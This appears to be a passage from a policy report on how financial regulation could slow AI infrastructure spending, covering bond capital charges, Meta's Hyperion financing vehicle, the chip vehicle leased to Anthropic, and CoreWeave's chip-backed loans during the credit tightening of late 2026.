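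Capital requirements hardly affect underwriters because they hold the bonds only briefly. A supervisor could go further and discourage banks from underwriting AI-related bonds, but foreign banks could take the work. Large companies already sell bonds abroad. Amazon, for example, issued its first sterling bond in September.

Rating agencies influence the price more, but the government can't order a downgrade of an AI developer it considers reckless. The SEC supervises the agencies, but a 2006 law forbids it to regulate the substance of their ratings.

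Under the capital charges adopted in 2021, a life insurer's basic capital requirement for a $100 bond is about $0.52 if the bond is rated AA− and $0.66 if it is rated one step lower, at A+. If capital costs ten percentage points more than other funding, as in the earlier bank example, the lower rating costs the insurer just over a cent more a year. Even tripling the charge on the AA− bond would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate the insurer needs.

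Concentration limits cap how much an investor can put into one company, so they could matter more. A model law that many states have drawn on bars a life insurer from putting more than 3% of its assets into one company's securities. Under that limit, an insurer with $200 billion of assets could hold up to $6 billion of Amazon's debt. It would take at least 29 such insurers to hold the $173.1 billion of long-term debt that Amazon had at the end of September. A mutual fund that calls itself diversified must keep most of its portfolio in holdings that are each 5% or less of its assets.

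Large bond buyers may be starting to reach their limits on big technology companies' debt. Investors placed orders for about 3.2 times the bonds Amazon offered in March, but only 2.5 times in a later $25 billion sale. That is still strong demand, and a bigger sale would draw a lower ratio anyway. The existing limits also apply to each company separately, like the cap on a bank's loans to one borrower, so an insurer that can't buy more Amazon bonds can still buy Alphabet's.

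### The downgrade of Oracle and the warning to Meta

S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB− on July 9, 2026, citing surging capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, so one more cut would move Oracle to speculative grade, or junk. Moody's rated Oracle one step higher but with a negative outlook. In the financial year that ended in May, Oracle's capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow, up from 47% four years earlier. It now owes $125 billion.

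The downgrade didn't visibly slow Oracle's spending. In the quarter that included it, capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and Oracle left its annual plan unchanged. The contracts in which customers supply the money may partly be a response to Oracle's weaker credit, or may equally reflect customers so short of computing capacity that they will pay in advance. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

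Meta is in much less danger. Its credit rating would have to fall seven steps to lose investment-grade status. On October 30 S&P kept the rating at AA− but changed the outlook from stable to negative, which means a cut is possible within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI. Unlike them, Meta has no large cloud business that rents out computing. S&P expects Meta's leverage, or debt relative to earnings, to rise from about 0.1 last year to more than 1.0 in 2027.

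Still, creditworthiness can weaken quickly at this rate of spending. FactSet wrote in July that downgrades of the four stronger hyperscalers were unlikely in the short to medium term. By early November, Yicai had cited an S&P report that put Amazon and Meta close to the leverage at which S&P would consider downgrading them.

### What one percentage point costs

If a rule, a downgrade or nervous investors added a full percentage point to the interest rate on all $305 billion of the bonds in the Bank of England's projection, the companies would pay about $3.05 billion more a year. That is about 0.4% of the combined $720 billion to $740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). With $400 billion of bonds, the extra interest would be $4 billion, or little more than 0.5% of that spending.

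The extra interest accumulates because companies keep paying it on each year's bonds until they mature. After five years of borrowing $305 billion a year at the higher rate, they would pay about $15 billion more a year, or 2% of this year's planned spending. For interest alone to cut first-year spending by 5%, the rate would have to rise by about twelve percentage points.

This arithmetic may understate the effect. A higher interest rate also raises the return a new data center must earn, so companies could drop projects that were barely worthwhile before. On an $8.2 billion campus financed entirely with debt, one percentage point adds $82 million a year in interest. That is noticeable but small compared with the $1.25 billion of value such a campus loses each year. Returns also appear high enough to absorb the increase. In its latest quarter, Oracle renewed or resold every expiring chip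 contract at 20% above the original price, and most of those chips were at least four years old.

Amazon's accounts show the same pattern. Its quarterly interest cost rose in a year from $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion, about 4% of the quarter's operating cash flow, and its capital expenditure kept rising. But Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to run into trouble if interest rates stay at their present level for more than a quarter or two. His concern covers the whole industry, though, including firms that borrow far more for their size than Amazon does.

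### When a cap or a downgrade would do more

A cap on borrowing would reduce the companies' capital expenditure much more than higher borrowing costs would. By FactSet's figure, new debt pays for 32% of that expenditure. If a rule halved the borrowing and the companies replaced two thirds of the lost funds, their capital expenditure would fall by about 5%, or $40 billion of this year's $760 billion. If they replaced none, it would fall by 16%.

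The replacement rate would depend on timing and on how many companies the cap covered. If the cap covered only Amazon, Amazon would probably sell shares instead, as Alphabet did in June. If it covered all the companies, they would have to sell shares at the same time. They could also free up little cash by cutting buybacks, which are already close to zero, and some savings are running down. A cap on all of them would therefore do the most damage if it were imposed suddenly, during the years when S&P expects free cash flow to be negative. But no American financial regulator has a general power to cap a solvent technology company's bond sales. Supervisors could restrict only the buyers they oversee, and foreign investors and private funds would be free to buy more.

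A downgrade needs no new law, but its effect depends heavily on the borrower's current rating. If Meta fell from AA− to A+, nearly all of its present lenders could keep lending. If Oracle fell from BBB− to BB+, funds that track investment-grade indexes would have to sell its bonds. Insurers' basic capital charge would rise from about $2.17 to $3.15 for every $100 of bonds, which is a modest cost, but many states also limit how much speculative-grade debt an insurer can own. Oracle would then need buyers in the much smaller market for speculative-grade bonds. A Wellington Management fund manager quoted by Yicai says AI infrastructure accounts for 20% of new bonds in that market this year, up from 5% in 2025.

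A cut to Oracle's credit rating could directly affect a frontier developer, OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, and much of Oracle's borrowing pays for capacity it has promised to OpenAI. If Oracle could no longer borrow enough to build on schedule, OpenAI would have to wait, find the money itself or rent from a provider with better credit. OpenAI has already signed a new agreement with Amazon's cloud business. But spare capacity is scarce (Oracle's own chips were 97.9% in use last quarter), so moving a large training project could take months even if another provider agreed to host it.

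## Data-center vehicles kept off the balance sheet

A technology company can keep the debt for a new campus off its balance sheet by having another company borrow the money and then renting the campus. Insurance Journal reports that bankers expect this to become the usual choice for AI data centers. Eren (2026) finds in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a rising share of AI infrastructure.

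### How a vehicle works

1. An investment firm's funds and a technology company set up an SPV and put in some equity. The technology company usually keeps a minority stake. The SEC supervises most fund managers but can't limit how much they invest.
2. The SPV borrows most of the money by selling notes privately to large investors. A bank normally arranges the sale, a rating agency assesses the notes, and life insurers, private credit funds and bond funds buy them. State insurance regulators decide how much capital an insurer needs for each note.
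3. Banks provide funding lines, which the SPV can draw on when it needs cash. Bank supervisors set the capital requirement for these lines.
4. The SPV buys or builds the data center. Its contractors and suppliers have no financial supervisor.
5. The technology company signs a lease. Its auditor checks how it records the lease, under accounting rules that the SEC enforces.
6. The rent pays the interest and repays the notes, and the SPV's owners keep what remains.

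The BIS article *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* counts these vehicles as "shadow borrowing" because years of rent replace one large payment. It also describes how trouble could reach the banks through their funding lines. An SPV might be unable to refinance its notes, private credit funds might pull back when borrowers need them, or a guarantee might fall due.

### What keeps the debt out of the tenant's accounts

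Accountants first have to decide whether the tenant controls the SPV. Under American rules, a company must include an SPV's debts in its own accounts if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's results and a significant share of the possible gains or losses. Even a tenant with a small shareholding may well have a significant share of the losses if it guarantees the building's value, so the decision often depends on who directs those activities.

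A tenant records nearly all leases longer than a year as liabilities, but only from the day it can use the building, and only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. If the tenant has guaranteed the building's value, it adds only the amount it will probably have to pay under the guarantee. A company can therefore sign a four-year lease on an unfinished campus, with options to stay for twenty years, and record nothing until the campus opens and about four years' rent after that. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

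These rules favour buildings over chips. If a lease covers most of an asset's useful life (accountants often use 75% as the threshold), the tenant must treat it as a finance lease, which analysts usually count as debt. A four-year lease covers a small part of a building's life but most of a chip's. Even a shorter chip lease puts a liability on the tenant's balance sheet once the chips arrive.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

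Hyperion is a campus of about two gigawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80% of the project and Meta kept 20%. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash to the joint venture. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion from the venture.

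Most of the money came from a vehicle called Beignet, which sold $27.3 billion of debt on October 16, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Morgan Stanley arranged the sale. S&P rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's rating. Funds run by the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion, or two thirds of it.

The $27 billion doesn't include chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus, scaled up to Hyperion's size, would need about $27 billion for buildings and power, and another $58 billion for computing equipment. The vehicle therefore pays for only about a third of a working campus.

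The campus should open in 2029. Meta can then rent it under five consecutive four-year leases, which end in 2049 when the debt matures. It can leave part or all of the campus at each renewal, in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. To reassure lenders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years, which covers all four renewals. The contract caps how much of a shortfall Meta would have to make up.

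Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta will certainly face one of two liabilities, more rent or a payment under the guarantee, yet records neither. This slightly overstates the case, because a high enough sale price would reduce the guarantee payment to zero, but Meta's accounts do leave out most of what it is likely to pay. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that EY, Meta's auditor, listed the accounting treatment as a key audit matter. That label marks an especially hard judgement and doesn't mean that EY disagreed with Meta.

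By a rough calculation based on four years of rent, Meta would record roughly $10 billion in 2029 for a campus with $27 billion of debt. If Beignet repaid that debt in equal instalments over twenty years at its 6.58% yield, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites an estimate that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due, which implies about $2.8 billion a year in rent from Meta. Four years of that rent, discounted at 6%, comes to a little under $10 billion.

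The 12-cent margin, which Schmedders considers very thin, matters less when one highly rated tenant owes a fixed rent than it would for a hotel, whose income changes every night. The lenders' main risks are that construction runs late or that Meta leaves and the guarantee pays too little.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta pays for this arrangement through an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the vehicle's debt. In return, Meta protects its credit rating and the high value investors place on a company with few heavy assets. The premium is useful evidence about price as a financial lever, because a rule that added half a point to the vehicle's interest rate would cost Meta less than the premium it already chose to pay.

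### The vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a deal to finance a vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The deal was to raise $34.5 billion through three groups of notes, according to Epoch AI.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | What protects the lender |
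|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Lease payments, chips, Broadcom's promise |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Lease payments, chips, Broadcom's promise |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Lease payments and chips, but only after A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding, the A1 and A2 lenders would be owed $30 billion. If the chips then sold for $12 billion, these lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the other $18 billion, while the B lenders would lose everything. Since Broadcom covers up to $29 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion.

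The remaining risk is that Broadcom can't pay in a slump, when it would also be losing chip sales. Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that backed complex debt before the 2008 crisis, and adds that if several labs defaulted together, used chips could flood the market.

Several regulated institutions took part. Apollo (2026) names Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS as lead arrangers of the A1 notes, a title that banks normally use for loans. If the A1 notes are entirely bank loans, a rule on bank lending would cover $6 billion of the $34.5 billion, or 17%. Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley found buyers for the A2 notes. Apollo owns Athene, a large seller of annuities, and Blackstone took part through its credit and insurance business. About half the total went to other investors, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion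 Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*.

The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, with roughly $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. They signed the contracts in 2026, so a capital charge introduced in 2027 would probably affect the next deal more than this one. There may be many more deals, because Broadcom (2026) expects the platform to supply over 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028 to labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's price, that much computing would cost up to $700 billion.

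Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic's chips. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers for Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some losses if Fluidstack stops paying. One of these projects, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% on its debt, perhaps because Google's support is conditional and limited, and doesn't remove the risk of construction delays.

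Amazon reportedly plans to raise up to $80 billion secured on hardware. That would be more than twice the size of the Anthropic deal and nearly half of the long-term debt Amazon had in September. Amazon has much stronger credit than Anthropic, so lenders would have less need for a chip supplier's promise. But the lease rules would make this debt harder to keep out of Amazon's accounts than debt secured on a building, and Amazon may mainly want access to lenders who want collateral.

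### Life insurers and their regulators

A life insurer that sells an annuity promises to make payments for decades, so it can hold notes that are hard to sell and earn extra interest in return. A twenty-year note backed by Meta's rent suits it well.

State regulators could make these notes less attractive to insurers by raising the capital charge. Treating an A+ note like Hyperion's as BBB− would more than triple the charge, but if capital costs the same as in the earlier bond example, the insurer would need only about 0.15 percentage points more interest. To add a full point, regulators would have to treat the note roughly like one rated B or B−, ten or eleven steps below A+. Insurers usually hold about twice the minimum capital, which would double the effect of any increase, but the lever would still be weak.

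Regulators can also raise the charge by challenging a rating. Since January 2026, staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, have been able to do this when they consider a rating at least three steps too generous. This could matter for privately rated notes, because fewer outsiders see their ratings.

Counting related debts together would probably do more than a higher charge. Meta has a second vehicle, Sopaipilla, which raised about $12.5 billion for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Under the model law's 3% limit, an insurer with $200 billion of assets could hold $6 billion of debt from each of Meta, Beignet and Sopaipilla, or $18 billion. If regulators treated all three as Meta, the combined limit would be $6 billion. American bank rules already combine loans to two borrowers when both rely on the same source of repayment and neither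 has another source. Meta's two vehicles arguably meet that test, although Meta itself has plenty of other income.

Offshore reinsurance weakens both measures. An American insurer can pay a reinsurer in Bermuda, often one with the same owner, to take over part of its annuity promises and the investment risk behind them. Bermuda's capital rules then apply to that part. If the insurer passes on 60% of the risk, an American capital charge affects only the other 40%. Bermuda also lets some insurers value their promises using the yield on the assets behind them, so holding higher-yielding notes can lower the reported value of the same promises. American regulators now require insurers to test whether the assets behind large reinsurance deals are adequate, but this checks solvency and doesn't restore the American capital charge.

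Some evidence would support tightening the rules on solvency grounds. The European Central Bank simulated a severe shock to private credit and found limited direct losses for eurozone institutions but larger knock-on effects, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

### Barr's warning about opacity

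A regulator can't count related debts together without knowing who holds them, and Barr warned that complex financing makes the holders hard to identify. Guarantees add to the difficulty because they move a loss from the lender to a large company that may seem unconnected to the loan. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of contacts in the Fed's latest survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, and that complex AI financing was among their worries.

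BIS officials worry more specifically that borrowers may pledge the same asset to more than one lender, Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports in *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一* ("BIS: the collapse of the AI bubble and circular financing"). If two lenders each count on the same $1 billion of chips, they have only $1 billion of collateral between them. American states keep public registers of secured loans but list them under the borrower's name, so a lender has to know which vehicle to look up.

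### Does the tenant's credit still stand behind the debt?

Defenders of these vehicles can argue that the opacity matters little when a strong company owes the rent. The ratings support this argument. Schmedders notes that when S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative in October, it did the same for both of Meta's vehicles. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) finds that investors price Hyperion's debt closer to US government bonds than to AI. Pimco also sold about half its holding at a profit, so other investors were willing to buy.

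The reply is mostly right about Hyperion, but Meta's guarantee has a cap and conditions, and lenders asked for an extra percentage point of interest. Having Meta as a tenant isn't always enough either, because if the developer runs out of money before the building opens, Meta has nothing to rent. CleanSpark, a lower-rated developer building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

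The reply is much weaker for a lab. The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, the highest speculative grade, and Anthropic reportedly offered Blackstone a yield of more than 10% to finance a later chip deal, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). For most of the June debt, lenders relied on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

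The same restriction would therefore affect the two companies very differently. If regulators closed vehicles like Beignet to insurers and banks, Meta could sell its own bonds instead, probably at a lower interest rate. The $27 billion is large but manageable for a company that plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative*, 2026). Meta's replacement rate would be close to one, although the extra debt on its balance sheet could make a downgrade more likely.

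Anthropic would have to find lenders willing to rely on its own credit, and in June such lenders supplied only $4.5 billion. If the $24 billion of A2 notes had paid the B notes' rate, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, since its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, but it might not find enough lenders even at that rate.

No financial supervisor can forbid Broadcom to give such guarantees, but insurance regulators could refuse to count them when setting capital charges. If regulators treated the A1 and A2 notes as BB+ debt, the notes would count toward many states' limits on speculative-grade debt. Insurers could then buy fewer of them, and Anthropic would depend more on private credit funds, which have no such limits.

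## Specialist cloud firms and loans secured on chips

CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and plans to spend almost three times that on data centers and equipment. It borrows much of the difference. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026) to about $46.9 billion three months later (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). If lenders can slow any part of the AI buildout, it is most likely the part built by specialist cloud firms like CoreWeave.

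### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave mostly uses delayed-draw term loans, in which the lender commits a sum at the start and pays it out in stages.

1. A customer signs a contract to rent computing capacity for several years.
2. The neocloud sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips, and to borrow against both.
3. The lender agrees to fund a share of the chips' cost, for example 80%. The neocloud pays the rest.
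4. The subsidiary draws the loan as the chips arrive, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it can't use yet.
5. The customer's payments cover running costs first, then interest and repayment. The parent company gets what remains.
6. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lender can take the chips and the income from the contract.

The loan agreement also contains covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting. Typically the subsidiary must hold a minimum amount of cash, and its income must exceed its loan payments by a set margin. If the margin is 20% and the payments are $257 million a year, the subsidiary needs an annual income of about $308 million after running costs. After a breach, the lender can usually keep surplus cash from the parent, refuse further draws on the loan or demand early repayment. Refusing further draws matters most for AI development because it stops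 chip purchases immediately.

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* attributes the company's lower borrowing costs to this structure and to the strong finances of many of its customers. The average interest rate on its debt fell by more than three percentage points in 2025.

| Date | Amount | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.5 billion | Lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ |
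| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | Pays for equipment to serve OpenAI |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | First chip-backed loan with an investment-grade rating |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | First sold to a wide group of investors who can trade it |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it |

Schmedders names the 2024 lenders, and Latham & Watkins (2025), the lenders' law firm in July 2025, describes the OpenAI loan. Moody's rated the March loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). CoreWeave's own bonds are rated junk, but the loan could earn a much better rating because its lenders have first claim on a particular customer's payments.

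The 2026 loans also gave financial supervisors more points of contact. An investment-grade rating makes a loan easier for insurers to hold, and the May loan opened the market to more investors, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Two large banks, JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ, arranged the August loan, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026).

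### What the lender recovers when chips age

Suppose a neocloud buys $1.25 billion of chips with a five-year loan at 9%, repaid in equal yearly instalments. The table compares what it still owes with two guesses about what the chips would sell for. Each year, the chips lose 20% of their original price in the slow case and 40% of their remaining value in the fast case.

| End of year | Owed on an 80% loan | Owed on a 60% loan | Chips' value, slow ageing | Chips' value, fast ageing |
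|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $833 million | $625 million | $1,000 million | $750 million |
| 2 | $651 million | $488 million | $750 million | $450 million |
| 3 | $452 million | $339 million | $500 million | $270 million |

If the customer fails at the end of the second year and the chips have aged slowly, both lenders get all their money back. If the chips have aged fast, the lender that funded 80% loses $201 million, nearly a third of what it is owed, and the lender that funded 60% loses $38 million. Selling costs would add to both losses.

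It is uncertain which case is closer to the truth. Faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and Chicago Booth notes that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. In the *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, CoreWeave's managers said that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips ended 2025 within 10% of where they began, and that prices for the older A100 rose. Oracle's recent contract renewals are also somewhat reassuring. But these prices come from a shortage of computing capacity. A lender would be most likely to seize chips in a slump, when that shortage might have ended.

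The August 2026 loan depends more on old chips than CoreWeave's earlier loans did. Customer contracts backed those loans until maturity, but this loan lasts about five years and its contracts average about three. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) attributes the difference to lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips. Under the repayment schedule in the table, the borrower would still owe 45% of the loan when a three-year contract ended, and would have to find a new customer for three-year-old chips.

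### Nvidia's promise to take unsold capacity

Nvidia has reduced this risk for some lenders. In September 2025 it signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold data-center capacity through early 2032. Chicago Booth describes this as Nvidia underwriting the resale value of its own hardware. But unlike the guarantor in a residual value guarantee, Nvidia would pay to use the chips, so the lender might not have to sell them.

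The August 2026 loan should mature in about August 2031, before Nvidia's commitment ends. If the commitment covers those chips, Nvidia could supply the income for the two years when the lenders have no customer contract to rely on.

But Nvidia couldn't support all of CoreWeave this way. The $6.3 billion comes to about $1 billion a year if spread evenly, while CoreWeave's interest cost $846 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Financial supervisors have no more power to stop Nvidia from making such promises than they have to stop Broadcom.

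### A higher rate or a smaller loan

In the same example, raising the interest rate on the neocloud's $1 billion loan from 9% to 12% increases the yearly payment from about $257 million to $277 million. Cutting the loan from 80% to 60% of the chips' cost, at the same interest rate, doubles the amount the owner must put in from $250 million to $500 million.

Suppose the chips earn $370 million a year after electricity and other running costs, and are worthless after five years. At an interest rate of 9%, the owner keeps $113 million a year after loan payments, a return of about 35% on its $250 million. At 12%, it keeps $93 million and earns about 25%, so it would still buy the chips. It could also recover the whole increase in loan payments by charging customers a few per cent more.

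With the smaller loan the return is about 23%, which is also attractive. But a neocloud with only $250 million of its own can now buy $625 million of chips instead of $1.25 billion, whereas the higher rate doesn't reduce its purchases. For a fast-growing company with little spare cash, a limit on how much it can borrow therefore reduces chip purchases more than a moderate rise in the interest rate.

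The result depends on how profitable the contract is. If the chips earned $330 million a year instead of $370 million, the higher rate would cut the owner's return from about 14% to less than 2%, too little to justify the risk. Some real projects may be close to that point. Dong Jing (2026) reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* ("Banks retreat and bonds sell at a discount") that borrowing costs on some data centers have come close to the return their developers need.

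CoreWeave has another reason to keep borrowing even when loans are expensive. At the end of 2025, it had committed to $38.5 billion of future payments on leases that hadn't started, mostly for data centers. Without chips for those buildings, it would owe rent on them but have no computing power there to sell.

American bank supervisors already have guidelines that cap property loans at 80% of the property's value for commercial construction and 65% for undeveloped land, although banks can make some exceptions. The guidelines don't cover chips. Extending similar limits to chips would be easy to justify on solvency grounds, because lenders lose much less on smaller loans when chips quickly become outdated.

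But a ceiling that applied only to banks could end up raising the cost of borrowing only slightly. If a bank lent the neocloud $750 million at 9% and a private credit fund lent the other $250 million at 14%, the neocloud would pay about $266 million a year on the two loans. That is $9 million more than on the original loan, and less than if it borrowed everything at 12%. The ceiling would halve chip purchases only if it also applied to the private fund, or if the fund had no money to lend.

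### The tightening of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, lenders became warier of AI borrowers without any regulator telling them to. This change is a rough test of what a financial lever would do.

Borrowing had been getting cheaper until the summer. In June the data-center developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave uses, down from 10% the previous November (Stan (2026), *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave sold bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October they yielded about 15%, while the average for speculative-grade debt was 8.41% (EconoTimes (2026), *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*). On November 6, Owen (2026) put the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond above 16% in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*. At that yield, a bond that pays 9.625% sells for roughly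 77 cents on the dollar.

Lenders then also began to limit how much they lent. On November 9 Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks had become reluctant to finance further deals, even ones with support from Anthropic or Google. Two of its sources said the banks' attitude had changed within days. Share prices had just fallen sharply, and the midterm elections had raised fears of tighter oversight of data centers. Many lenders already held a lot of AI debt. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that "debt investors' books have become full".

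Nebius, a neocloud listed in New York, explored selling high-yield bonds in September and dropped the plan in October, but it still raised money that month through a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* suggests that lenders see Nebius as a much safer borrower than CoreWeave. CoreWeave's margin over the benchmark rate is three percentage points higher, the same gap as in the worked example.

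QTS, a data-center operator that Blackstone owns, sought about $800 million in November but raised only about $300 million, of which $200 million was a bank loan not yet priced. 李 (2026), in *长线买家已“吃不下”AI债* ("Long-term buyers can't stomach more AI debt"), attributes the shortfall to some investors wanting a higher yield and others already owning so much QTS debt that they couldn't buy more. Blackstone reportedly refused to pay more because a high rate on this deal could have raised the cost of its other borrowing. QTS has an investment-grade rating and large technology companies as tenants, so a weaker developer would probably have done worse.

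CoreWeave's response is the most informative. On November 10 its finance chief said the company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 at current yields. It nevertheless raised its revenue forecast, and its spending is still rising, with capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion forecast for 2026. It found money in other places:

- Customers should provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, roughly what CoreWeave spends on capital projects in an average quarter.
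- It had raised about $4.2 billion in the third quarter from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares.
- It set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares.
- It planned another loan secured on customer contracts, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%.

By late November banks were preparing CoreWeave's new loan, which relies on payments from Meta (Ehsan 2026, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*). The 7% rate was close to what Applied Digital had paid in June. The similar rates don't show that credit was as easy to get as in June, because CoreWeave expected an investment-grade rating for its loan, while Applied Digital had sold junk bonds. But a neocloud with a creditworthy customer could still borrow at less than half the yield on its own bonds.

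Each loan that takes first claim on a good contract leaves less for the owners of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which may be part of the reason the price of those bonds has fallen so far. CoreWeave's interest in the third quarter was already four times its operating income. If lenders eventually charged three percentage points more interest on all of its debt, it would owe another $1.4 billion a year. Higher borrowing costs could therefore weaken CoreWeave over several years, even though they haven't stopped it from buying chips this year.

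The episode suggests that the replacement rate is high for a neocloud with customers like Meta, at least in the short run. Those customers supplied part of the replacement, and no bank supervisor could have prevented that. The rate may be much lower for smaller firms. In late October Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail for lack of new financing, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) ("AI debt financing surges").

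Regulators should be careful with this evidence, though, because the tightening is only weeks old and loans signed earlier are still paying out. Lenders also pulled back partly because they doubted that AI spending would earn enough, a worry that The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) traces to October. If a rule restricted lending while everyone was still optimistic about AI, other investors would be more willing to replace the lost funding.

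### Which frontier developers rent from neoclouds

CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI has committed up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031 under one agreement, and Meta initially committed up to $14.2 billion through December 2031, according to passages of CoreWeave's annual filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Anthropic relies on Fluidstack for some of its data centers, and the developer Volta marketed $5 billion of debt in October for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw the deal's high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous.

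The labs don't publish the share of their computing that comes from neoclouds, but the available figures suggest it is a minority for the largest ones. Meta's commitment averages about $2.3 billion a year, less than 2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. CoreWeave had just over 850 megawatts of active power for all its customers at the end of 2025, less than the capacity covered by the single chip deal that Apollo and Blackstone financed for Anthropic. If power use followed revenue, all customers other than Microsoft together used less than 300 megawatts. Some of Microsoft's share may have served OpenAI, so OpenAI's dependence is harder to judge than Meta's.

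CoreWeave's capital expenditure is about 3% of the $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion estimated for the whole buildout in 2026. If a limit on loan size halved CoreWeave's spending because it couldn't raise the money another way, the total would fall by between 1% and 2%, even if nobody else bought the chips. The limit would most hurt a lab that needed a particular neocloud campus for its next training run and couldn't quickly find space elsewhere.

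## What happens when regulators restrict bank lending

A limit on bank loans slows a neocloud only if no other lender makes up the difference. American regulators in effect began testing this in 2013, when they pressed banks to stop making risky loans to heavily indebted companies without putting the same pressure on other lenders. The loans had little to do with AI, but the episode lets us follow a financial lever from its first draft to its repeal twelve years later.

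### The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans

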